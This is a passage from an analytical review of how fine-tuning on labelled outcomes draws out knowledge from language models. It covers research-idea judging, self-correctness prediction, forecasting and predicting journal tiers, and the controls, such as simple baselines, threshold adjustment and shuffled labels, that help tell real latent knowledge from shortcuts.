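Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing to see how hard the task is for people. Five researchers judged each of 45 of the test pairs, spending an average of nine minutes on each pair. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best-scoring researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, gave a combined total of 27 correct pairs (60.0%).

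The scoring favoured the experts, who gave one verdict per pair and so had a 50% chance of guessing right, while the system had to be right with the pair presented in both orders. But the system's lead of 15.5 percentage points amounts to only seven pairs and could be luck, since the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points if the two sets of verdicts were independent. The experts had also not studied 6,000 labelled comparisons, so they were closer to the prompted model than to the trained one. Their poor results do suggest that the descriptions contain no obvious clue to the winner.

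The stress tests check for less obvious giveaways. For each suspected feature, the researchers split the test set into pairs where the feature points to the winner and pairs where it points to the loser. A model that relied on the feature alone would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. The system was little affected by how recent an idea was and slightly favoured longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it much.

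The researchers then had a language model propose 500 further features from small samples of ideas that the system had preferred or rejected. They kept 289 after dropping those too lopsided to test. The system averaged 81.3% when the feature favoured the winner and 68.5% when it favoured the loser. On 34 features, it scored below 62% when the feature favoured the loser. One of these was how closely an idea was tailored to a specific domain or task, where the two scores were 80.6% and 62.0%.

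These results make it very unlikely that one simple feature explains the system's performance. They are weaker evidence against many features that each help a little, which together might produce about the average difference of nearly 13 points. We would also expect such a difference if some of the features really do make ideas work better. Wen and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out spurious features. The effect of recency also varies between studies. Qwen3-8B, trained on bare labels, scored 84.9% when the newer idea had won and 69.7% when the older one had.

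The last test used ideas that had never appeared online, so their results could not have leaked into the pretraining data. An earlier study had paid researchers to carry out 35 ideas, half of them AI-generated, at an average of 103 hours each. Pairing each idea with its baseline and dropping ties left 33 pairs, of which the fine-tuned system got 21 right, or 63.6%. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%. There is no score for untuned GPT-4.1 on these pairs, so the elicitation gap cannot be calculated. The paper also does not report how often the baseline won, which is the accuracy that always picking the baseline would achieve.

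### Labels for the model's own answers

A label can also record whether the model's own answer to a question was right. These labels seem especially well suited to elicitation. If a model has some internal sign of whether it can answer a question correctly, a few labels might be enough to connect that sign to its stated confidence.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, graded about 20,000 answers from each of six small open models and compared ways of predicting which were right. They prompted the model in two ways, asking either whether the answer was true or how confident it was. They also trained a probe on the frozen model and fine-tuned the model itself with LoRA.

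The paper compares the methods on two measures. Calibration error is the average difference between the confidence given and the share of answers that were right. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing at random scores 50%. Fine-tuning beat prompting on both. The probe did well on multiple-choice questions, but changing the models' weights worked considerably better on open-ended ones. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 labels was enough to beat prompting, and worked almost as well as using 20,000.

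The gain carried over to programming, which the training data did not include. On 62 easy coding problems, AUROC rose from 66.2% to 85.1% for Mistral 7B and from 56.9% to 80.0% for LLaMA-2 7B. The LLaMA-2 result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model solved only two of the problems (3.2%).

Kapoor and colleagues tested what the model had learned from the labels by keeping each question and its label but replacing the model's answer with a wrong one. A model trained on this data can learn which kinds of question tend to be answered incorrectly, but not how to judge whether an answer fits its question. It did about as well as the probe and clearly worse than the model trained on the real answers. So part of the gain came from learning which questions are hard, and part from judging the answers themselves.

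However, a model can judge answers without self-knowledge. After training, Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's mistakes better than LLaMA-2 7B predicted its own. A classifier that used only general-purpose text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) from an unrelated model rivalled the probe. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence that a model has information about its own reliability that other models lack.

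In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) had various models predict whether Llama 3.1 8B had correctly answered questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked yes or no | 74.1% | 0.219 | 0.807 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked for a percentage | 76.4% | 0.160 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-32B, shown five similar past cases | 81.1% | 0.103 | 0.862 |
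| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on Llama's record | 79.2% | 0.017 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on eight models' records | 82.0% | 0.023 | 0.890 |

Fine-tuning on Llama's record cut the calibration error by more than 90% but raised AUROC by only five points. Prompted Qwen3-8B could already rank the answers fairly well, and its errors were mostly in the probabilities it gave. Correcting those probabilities does not require changing any weights. When Xiao and colleagues tested a trained model on a new set of trivia questions, its calibration error was 0.105. Adjusting its outputs with 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.031 and left AUROC at 0.896. An elicitation gap measured in calibration error would mostly reflect this kind of adjustment.

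The model trained on eight models' records also predicted Qwen3-8B's mistakes better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. This supports the paper's claim that predicting correctness is a general skill. Its comparison of Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B is less convincing. Both were trained to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama 3 70B would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama 3 70B answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done just as well. Neither model had learned enough for the comparison to reveal a difference in self-knowledge.

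Other work suggests that models carry some information about their errors that they fail to state. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) studies internal signs of confidence. In one part of the study, researchers replaced a model's answer with an easily recognized wrong one. A probe predicted whether the model would go on to correct it with an AUROC of 0.82, while the model's stated confidence barely beat chance. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models give worse-calibrated confidence than comparable models without that training. Fine-tuning on labelled outcomes may therefore partly undo damage from an earlier stage of training, which would be elicitation in a fairly strict sense.

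### Forecasting questions

Forecasts about world events provide a steady supply of labels, since every question eventually resolves. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of SFT to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions that a program generated from news articles. The model wrote out its reasoning and a probability four times for each question, and training favoured the attempts that gave the actual outcome a higher probability. All the training forecasts dated from before February 2025, and the test forecasts dated from that month onward.

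They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. These are the results on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompted once | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 |
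| Qwen3-235B, prompted once | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 |

The prompted model did barely better than always forecasting 50%, and the trained one beat a model seven times its size. However, if a share $q$ of the questions resolve "yes", always forecasting $q$ gives a Brier score of $q(1 - q)$, which is below the trained model's 0.179 whenever $q$ is under about 23%. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports a share of 18.8% for one type of question in a Metaculus tournament in early 2025, which would give a score of 0.153. Turtel and colleagues do not include this baseline, so the model may have learned little more than that most questions resolve "no".

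Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, show that language models do not always beat the base rate. On questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, four prompted Claude models beat it by 0.024 to 0.033, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did not beat it significantly. Some of the benefit of fine-tuning may also be available without it. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a small calibrator that adjusts a prompted model's probabilities, and the adjusted probabilities were better calibrated than those of models fine-tuned for forecasting.

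Mantic, a forecasting company, reports a base-rate baseline in its post for Thinking Machines. On a scale where always predicting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, always predicting the base rate of 18.8% scored 22.3. The model gpt-oss-120b scored 38.6 when prompted and 45.8 after training on about 10,000 resolved questions, slightly ahead of the best prompted model. The prompted model had already beaten the base rate, so learning the base rate is a less likely explanation for the gain. However, the test questions come from the second quarter of 2025 and the training questions run until December 2025, so training questions can reveal test answers. For example, a question about a government's plans for the autumn can reveal who won an election in May.

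Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, were stricter about dates. They point out that Qwen3 has no official knowledge cut-off, which also casts some doubt on the dates that Turtel and colleagues used. They therefore trained on events up to April 2025, when Qwen3's developers released the weights, and tested on events from May to August. They used questions answered with a name or a place instead of yes or no, because a model that reasons badly still gets half of yes-or-no questions right, and training then rewards the bad reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B kept improving as the training set grew to about 50,000 questions, and gained about 25 points in accuracy.

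That curve is very different from the one for a model's own answers, where 1,000 labels produced most of the improvement. This may mean that forecasting takes more teaching, but outcomes are also noisy labels. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, and each time the label counts against a good forecast. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better results from training on prediction-market prices, which would give that event a label near 0.70. However, training on prices is a worse test of elicitation, because prices contain traders' judgement and the model is learning from their forecasts.

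## A worked case: predicting journal tier from research ideas

Language models can also learn to predict where research will be published. Researchers in most fields broadly agree on which journals are the most prestigious, so the journal an article appears in can serve as a rough grade. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned models to predict that grade from a short summary of an article's idea. They began with management and economics. Two months later, they extended the work to eight social sciences in a revision titled *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*.

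They interpret the result as elicitation. They hypothesized that language models already represent what separates the grades, but that prompting cannot elicit it. Yet they also write that taste "was always deposited in the institutional record", which would mean that the labels supplied it. The study includes enough detail to test these explanations against each other, at least for GPT-4.1.

### From articles to labels

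In management, Gong and colleagues sorted 19 journals into four tiers:

| Tier | Journals |
|---|---|
| Exceptional | Academy of Management Journal, Academy of Management Review, Administrative Science Quarterly, Journal of Applied Psychology, Organization Science, Strategic Management Journal |
| Strong | Journal of Management, Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes, Personnel Psychology |
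| Fair | Human Resource Management, Human Relations, Journal of Management Studies, Journal of Organizational Behavior, Leadership Quarterly |
| Limited | Group & Organization Management, Journal of Business and Psychology, Journal of Managerial Psychology, Journal of Organizational Behavior Management, Journal of Personnel Psychology |

The label depends only on the journal, so a weak article in a top journal counts as exceptional. A language model condensed each article into 120–150 words covering the problem, the gap in earlier work, the research question, the approach and the claimed contribution. It was instructed to leave out the journal, the authors, the results and the details of the methods, and not to make a weak idea sound better.

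The models trained on 4,479 management summaries from 2020–2025. The test set had 120 summaries of articles published after June 2025, 30 from each tier. The other seven fields had 200 test summaries each, again split evenly, and the training sets ranged from 2,094 to 5,593 summaries. The training target was the one-word name of the tier. Training all four management models cost less than $300.

### Results in eight fields

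Guessing would score 25%. The best fine-tuned model in each field did far better:

| Field | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Psychology (multidisciplinary) | 85.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% |
| Management | 59.2% |
| Political science | 58.5% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% |

Prompted models mostly scored near chance. Across all 1,520 test summaries, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% when it answered directly and 31.2% when it reasoned at length first. Some did better, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached 46.0% in economics without any training on journal labels.

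The management study had the widest range of comparisons, including 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers:

| Who assigned the tiers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading models from early 2026, prompted (average) | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers (individual average) | 31.7% |
| Experts (individual average) | 36.2% |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason first | 40.3% |
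| Junior researchers (majority vote) | 40.8% |
| Experts (majority vote) | 41.6% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0–59.2% |

The experts' majority vote excludes 31 summaries with tied votes. It also pools several judgements, so comparing it with the average single model is unfair. When Gong and colleagues pooled the votes of the eleven prompted models and dropped ties, those models reached 38.6%, close to the experts. The experts spent a median of about 15 minutes on eight summaries and, unlike the fine-tuned models, had no labelled examples to learn from.

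The reinforcement-learning result fits earlier evidence that written reasoning can hurt judgements of this kind, but the comparison with SFT wasn't controlled. The reward was 1 for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one, as long as the written reasoning and the final answer agreed. A model that couldn't distinguish the tiers would average 0.40 by always answering "strong", but only 0.325 by always answering "exceptional". The reward therefore favoured the middle tiers, whereas the test gives no credit for a neighbouring tier. One of the two reasoning models also differed in size from every model in the SFT experiment.

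### Prompted models used only some of the tiers

Most prompted models put nearly everything into two or three tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 87% of the management summaries "strong", and six of the eleven leading models never used "limited". The four models that Gong and colleagues fine-tuned had the same problem beforehand. The table shows how many summaries each of these four placed in each tier, where the correct number is always 30.

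| Model | Exceptional | Strong | Fair | Limited | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 49 | 57 | 0 | 32.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 30 | 85 | 5 | 0 | 25.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 22.5% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47 | 71 | 2 | 0 | 26.7% | 59.2% |

Gong and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences has made models too agreeable to give low grades. That may contribute, but the prompt could produce the same pattern. It defines "limited" research as lacking both novelty and usefulness, and gives pseudo-problems as an example. Every article in the test had passed peer review at an established journal, so the label, taken literally, probably fits few of them. The prompt also omits that the four tiers are equally common, which the fine-tuned models could learn from their roughly balanced training labels.

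Gong and colleagues tried only three prompt wordings, all without solved examples. They left examples out because a journal label is a noisy measure of an idea's quality and might mislead the model. But the 4,479 training labels are noisy in the same way, and fine-tuning worked despite the noise. Solved examples might have shown the prompted models where one tier ends and the next begins, as they seem to have done with Huang and Wang's product reviews.

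### How much of the gain is threshold placement

Comparing two ideas doesn't require deciding where one tier ends and the next begins. Gong and colleagues showed models 300 pairs of management research summaries, each pair drawn from different tiers, and asked which idea was stronger without mentioning the tiers. GPT-4.1 picked the higher-tier idea 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% afterwards. Without fine-tuning, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 78.7%. Models that were barely above chance at assigning tiers could therefore rank ideas fairly well.

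The threshold model from the discussion of prompting can convert these scores into the accuracy GPT-4.1 would have at assigning tiers if its thresholds were well placed. This calculation is not in the paper. It assumes that the model gives each summary a score with normally distributed noise, that the noise is equally large in every tier, that the average scores of neighbouring tiers are equally far apart, and that the same scores determine both the tiers and the comparisons. Half of the 300 pairs were one tier apart, a third were two apart and a sixth were three apart, so the distance $\delta$ between neighbouring tiers has to satisfy

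$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{3\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \text{share of pairs right}.$$

The results for GPT-4.1 are:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs right | 76.0% | 84.3% |
| Implied $\delta$ | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Implied four-way accuracy, thresholds well placed | 44% | 53% |
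| Actual four-way accuracy | 32.5% | 55.0% |

On these assumptions, better thresholds alone would have raised untrained GPT-4.1 from 32.5% to about 44%, which is roughly half of its 22.5-point gain. Better ranking accounts for another 9 points, and the remaining 2 are well within sampling error.

The estimate is rough. The 95% range for the 44% would run from about 40% to 49% even if the 300 pairs were independent, and they are not, because they reuse the same 120 summaries. The assumption about the scores may also be too generous, since a model that sees two ideas side by side could notice differences it would miss when grading one at a time.

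Equal spacing is the easiest assumption to check. For the untrained model, it predicts 67%, 82% and 91% of pairs right at one, two and three tiers apart, and the actual figures were 69%, 79% and 90%. The fit is worse after training, with predictions of 75%, 91% and 98% against actual scores of 79%, 89% and 92%. Within the pairs that were one tier apart, the spacing was clearly unequal:

| Tiers compared | GPT-4.1 before | GPT-4.1 after |
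|---|---|---|
| Limited and fair | 88% | 88% |
| Fair and strong | 66% | 84% |
| Strong and exceptional | 54% | 64% |

The paper gives the lower two rows in its main text. The top row comes from subtracting those two from the total for neighbouring tiers, assuming each type of pair made up 50 of the 150, as the reported percentages suggest. Redoing the calculation with unequal spacing gives about 47% before training and 58% after, so threshold placement would account for nearly two-thirds of the gain. The unequal-spacing calculation predicts too many correct answers for tiers further apart, so it probably overstates both figures.

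The top row is the study's best evidence of elicitation. Untrained GPT-4.1 never called a management summary "limited", yet it identified the limited idea in 44 of 50 comparisons with a fair one, the same number as after training. For that distinction, fine-tuning only had to teach it when to use the label. Between fair and strong ideas, however, training improved the ranking itself, which corrected thresholds cannot explain.

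Gong and colleagues scored the untrained models by the probabilities they gave to the four labels. One could test the estimate directly by using those probabilities to rank the 120 summaries by expected tier, then cutting the list into quarters, with no change to the weights. If GPT-4.1 then scored about 44%, the elicitation gap would shrink from 22.5 points to about 11. The test would also be worth running on the three smaller models, because they do not appear in the comparison results and the estimate for GPT-4.1 may not apply to them.

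The experts seem to have had a similar difficulty. They agreed on an idea's tier barely more often than chance would predict (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.047, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their Krippendorff's alpha, which gives credit for near misses, was 0.307. They shared a rough sense of which ideas were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places.

### Confidence

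Fine-tuning also made the models' confidence informative. Gong and colleagues averaged the probabilities from two of the management models and found a calibration error of 0.073. The chat version of GPT-5.2 had confidence close to 100% in nearly every answer, and its calibration error was 0.657.

Each model's most confident predictions were usually right. For the averaged pair, the top tenth were all correct, but that is only 12 summaries, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100%. In the larger sample, accuracy on the most confident tenth of predictions averaged 94.6% across three models in each of the eight fields. Political science was weakest, at 75% to 90% depending on the model.

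Gong and colleagues call this self-knowledge, but the training loss could explain it more simply. The loss heavily penalizes confidence in a wrong label, so a model trained on thousands of labels learns to give lower probabilities when the summary is ambiguous, without needing any insight into its own reliability. Good calibration also doesn't show that the model is judging quality. If some summaries revealed their journal and others did not, a model that relied on those clues would also be confident and right about some summaries and unsure about the rest.

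### Shorter summaries and older labels

To check whether the models had merely learned how ambitious ideas are usually presented, Gong and colleagues tested two of them on summaries of 40–60 words, which keep the research question but omit most of the theory and the claims about the question's importance. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, barely above the 30.8% it got without fine-tuning.

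GPT-4.1 had evidently learned something that doesn't depend on the framing. Nano may have relied on the framing, but its thresholds also moved. On the short summaries, it never answered "strong" and called 73 of the 120 ideas "fair". Seven of the 13 it called "exceptional" were in that tier, so it had kept some ability to rank. The untrained models shifted in the same direction. Untrained nano called 85 of the full summaries "strong" and 88 of the short ones "fair". The ratings these models give therefore depend partly on how much text describes an idea.

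Training on older labels also lowered the models' scores. Gong and colleagues trained two models on 3,368 management articles from 2015–2020 and tested them on the same recent summaries. Qwen3-30B scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% when trained on recent articles, and GPT-4.1-nano scored 43.3% instead of 57.5%. The models trained on older labels rated too many ideas as exceptional. The researchers think these models learned an outdated standard, because top journals have since become harder to get into.

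If fine-tuning only directed a model to a distinction it already had, old labels should work nearly as well as new ones once the thresholds are corrected. The drop of 12 to 14 points with old labels is probably due in part to threshold placement, and some of it may come from having a quarter fewer examples. But journals also change which subjects and methods they favour, and a model can learn those preferences from recent labels, so some of the drop may come from not having learned them.

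### The role of the base model

In management, Qwen3-4B reached 59.2% after training and GPT-4.1 reached 55.0%. With 120 test items, the four-point difference could easily be chance, but the much larger model showed no sign of an advantage. In Wen and colleagues' study of research ideas, by contrast, GPT-4.1 gained far more from the same labels than the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo did.

A stronger model should have an advantage if the task depends on knowledge from pretraining. But in management, a model with 4 billion parameters performed just as well, which suggests that much of the signal came from the labels and was simple enough for a small model to learn.

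The equal scores could also reflect a limit on how well any judge can predict the journal from the idea alone. Gong and colleagues point out that where an article ends up depends on its execution, its writing and the reviewers it happens to get. If that limit were around 60% in management, a small model and a large one could both reach it, and the large model's extra knowledge would not show in the scores.

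The choice of base model mattered somewhat more in the other fields. Qwen3-30B averaged about 64% across all eight fields and Qwen3-4B about 58%, with a gap of more than 11 points in sociology. A bigger model from the same family therefore performs better after training on the same labels, but this advantage is small compared with the 20 to 60 points by which both models beat chance.

Models with equal scores can also have learned different things. When Gong and colleagues tested the management models on the other seven fields without further training, GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% and the three smaller models 32% to 33%. GPT-4.1 had also done far better than nano with short summaries. It may have connected the labels to broader distinctions it already had, while the smaller models may have relied more on patterns specific to management summaries.

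### Can the topic give away the journal?

The management tiers differ in subject matter as well as prestige. Strategic Management Journal, in the exceptional tier, specializes in company strategy. None of the five limited-tier journals does, and most of them focus on people at work. Academy of Management Review publishes theory rather than new data, so a summary with no study in it points to the exceptional tier. A summary about leadership may point to Leadership Quarterly, in the fair tier, and one about using feedback and rewards to change employees' behaviour may point to Journal of Organizational Behavior Management, in the limited tier.

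These clues are imperfect because general journals such as Academy of Management Journal and Journal of Management publish on many of the same subjects. Even so, if a model could use the topic and type of study to rule out two of the four tiers for every summary, it would score 50% by guessing between the other two. The test set covers 15 research areas, but Gong and colleagues do not describe matching the topics across tiers.

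Gong and colleagues report no baseline from a simple text classifier, such as one that counts words, which would help show how well these clues predict the tier. Trained on the same 4,479 summaries, such a classifier could learn which subjects go with which tiers, but it could hardly judge whether an idea is original. If it scored 50%, little of the fine-tuned models' success would require scientific taste, but the topic explanation would look much weaker if it scored only 30%.

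Psychology is where I would expect the problem to be worst.

The 85.5% figure there is hard to reconcile with the researchers' point that execution, writing and luck strongly influence where an article appears. Judging ideas alone should produce a much lower figure, so the summaries probably also contain clues about which journals publish which kinds of work.

One of Gong and colleagues' replies to the worry about superficial cues is that the summaries are standardized and leave out the journal, the authors and the findings. However, their published examples still mention the type of study. One summary, about whether gaming skills on a CV help job applicants, describes a two-by-two experiment, and another describes a three-wave survey of employees and their partners. Some of the original style also remains, because the researchers instructed the summarizing model to keep the authors' own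 terms and level of theoretical sophistication. When the researchers tried a prompt that named groups of journals, the models began listing journals and looking for stylistic signs of them, so the researchers dropped that prompt. But fine-tuning on journal labels rewards the use of any such sign that helps predict the label.

They also point to the short summaries, on which GPT-4.1 kept most of its accuracy. This is good evidence that its accuracy doesn't depend on length or framing, but the short version of the gaming study still mentions hiring, so the topic clue remains. The comparison test has the same limitation. It removes the tier names, but a model that has learned to associate strategy research with top journals can still use that association to choose between two ideas.

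Their results in other fields are harder to explain by topic. GPT-4.1 scored 29.5% on economics before any training and 43.5% after training on management alone. Knowing what Leadership Quarterly publishes doesn't help a model recognize an economics journal, so something more general must have carried over. The model may have learned partly what makes research important. But training on management labels also taught it to use all four tiers, and better thresholds would raise its economics score even if its ranking had not improved. A comparison test in economics, before and after the management training, would distinguish these explanations. The best models trained on each field's own labels averaged 65.3% across the seven fields, compared with 37.9% for GPT-4.1 trained on management labels, so most of what the labels contribute is specific to the field.

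### Citations instead of journals

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) takes its labels from citations. The researchers trained one model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers had the greater impact, then used it to train a second, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. They call this method reinforcement learning from community feedback. Scientific Judge outperformed GPT-5.2, and Scientific Thinker's ideas had higher predicted impact than those of the baseline models.

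The judge compares papers in pairs, so misplaced thresholds cannot account for its advantage. Matching the two papers by field and date would also remove the broadest topic clues, which remain in the journal-tier study. However, citations are biased toward well-known researchers and fashionable subjects. The judge in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* also learned from 700,000 matched pairs, more than 100 times as many examples as any journal model trained on a single field. With that much data, a high score is weak evidence that the model could already tell which papers would have an impact, because it could have learned this from the labels.

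## Ruling out shortcuts, leaks and learned label habits

A model that predicts journal tiers may be judging ideas, or it may have learned which subjects each journal publishes. Researchers separate such explanations with controls, which are experiments that rule out one explanation and measure how much of the gain from fine-tuning remains. Each control addresses a different explanation, so a good case for latent knowledge needs several.

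Researchers have tried many of these controls on Centaur, a model that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. Each training text is a transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, what the person saw, which keys they pressed and often what happened next. Only the key presses counted towards the loss.

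They trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest, then tested on experiments that are not in Psych-101. The table gives the average loss per choice (lower is better). The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists devised for particular kinds of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
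| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three options with uncertain rewards | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for untuned Llama. Binz and colleagues say their approach draws on the "vast knowledge" in language models. But a model could also learn people's habits, such as pressing the same key again, from ten million examples without any knowledge of psychology.

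### Simple classifiers, label frequencies and thresholds

The cheapest control is a word-count classifier trained on the same labels. It ignores word order and gives a text $x$ a score for each label $y$:

$$\text{score}_y(x) = b_y + \sum_w c_w(x)\,v_{w,y}$$

Here $c_w(x)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in $x$, and training sets the weights $v_{w,y}$ and the constants $b_y$. The classifier has no pretraining, so everything it gets right comes from the labels. If it matches the fine-tuned language model, the gain from fine-tuning is not evidence of latent knowledge.

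*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2026) describes a clue that a word-count classifier would catch. In multiple-choice reading tests, "All above choices are correct" is often the right option, and fine-tuned models learn to favour it even when it is wrong. The classifier would miss subtler clues, such as a style of argument typical of one journal, so if it fails, that rules out only crude clues. If it performs as well as the language model, the two may still work differently. Checking whether they get the same items wrong would help show whether they do.

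Sequences of choices need other simple baselines. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) used four, which predict the next choice from how common each option is, how often people repeat their last choice, which choice tends to follow each option, and the choice made a fixed number of steps back.

Without the word weights, the classifier has only the constants $b_y$ and gives every text the same answer. A tuned model that does no better than this classifier has learned only how common each label is. Researchers sometimes omit this baseline, as Turtel and colleagues did in their forecasting study.

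One can also keep the untuned language model and train nothing but the constants:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{b_y}$$

With four journal tiers, only three of the constants are free, because adding the same amount to all four changes nothing. If adjusting those three recovers the whole gain from fine-tuning, the untuned model already ranked the items about as well as the tuned one. That would be evidence that fine-tuning drew out knowledge the model already had rather than teaching it something new, although the ranking may itself rely on a shortcut learned in pretraining. For GPT-4.1 on management journals, better thresholds would probably recover between half and two-thirds of the gain.

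Centaur may have learned similar habits, such as predicting only valid keys and matching how unpredictably people choose. To check whether fine-tuning on any data would improve predictions, Binz and colleagues tested three versions of Llama trained for other purposes, such as following instructions or reasoning. None predicted people better than plain Llama. But these versions were a weak comparison, because such training usually makes models worse at predicting people, as Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*.

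A closer control would fine-tune Llama on the Psych-101 transcripts with each person's key presses shuffled. The model could still learn the format and how often each key comes up, but not how choices depend on what people saw.

### Random weights and weaker pretraining

If pretraining supplied the distinction, the distinction should be much harder to learn from the same labels without pretraining. Researchers can test this by training the same architecture from random weights. If the randomly initialized model does as well as the pretrained one, latent knowledge is not needed to explain the result.

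If a network with random weights fails the task, the result is harder to interpret than if it succeeds. Such a network cannot read English, and a few thousand one-word labels will not teach it to, so it might fail to predict journal tiers even if the labels contained everything there is to learn about journals. Binz and colleagues used a randomly initialized model only when they compared models' activations with brain scans.

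A small pretrained model is a better comparison because it can already read. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. On new people in familiar experiments, a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a LoRA rank of at least 32 matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. Fine-tuning mattered roughly ten times as much as size. Much of Centaur's accuracy on these experiments therefore probably came from the ten million choices in Psych-101, since a far smaller model could reach the same accuracy by training on them.

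Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments outside Psych-101. The eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely had losses between 0.788 and 1.033 on these experiments, and between 0.509 and 0.537 on the familiar ones. All fourteen tuned models beat untuned Qwen3-14B on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. We would expect this if the labels mostly taught habits specific to each experiment and pretraining supplied something more general. It isn't proof, because a larger model may also learn more general patterns from the same labels.

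### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels across the training examples breaks any link between text and label, so a model trained on the shuffled data should do no better than chance on new items. If it does better, something is wrong with the procedure. For instance, the prompt may contain the answer.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clean result. Its probes, which read information from a network's activations, scored between 94% and 100% on three formal tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of the baseline on every task. But this test can't rule out shortcuts. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to shortcuts as well as to real knowledge, so a model that relies entirely on a shortcut will also beat one trained on shuffled labels.

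Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control that leaves some structure in place. They were studying probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. A powerful probe may owe its accuracy to its own training labels. In their control task, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "table" might always have tag 7. Nothing about grammar predicts these tags, but a probe with enough capacity can memorize them. They define selectivity as

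$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose one probe gets 97% of parts of speech right and 93% of the random tags. Its selectivity is 4 points, and its high accuracy could easily come from memorizing words. Another probe gets 95% and 70%, so its selectivity is 25 points. The second probe is better evidence that the model represents parts of speech, even though slightly less accurate. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tend to be more selective on this task than probes with a hidden layer, at similar accuracy.

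A probe could be highly selective because of a shortcut. If a model's activations encode an article's topic, and topic predicts the journal's tier, a very simple probe for tier could be highly selective without using any information about quality. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is too strong a conclusion when such a shortcut is available.

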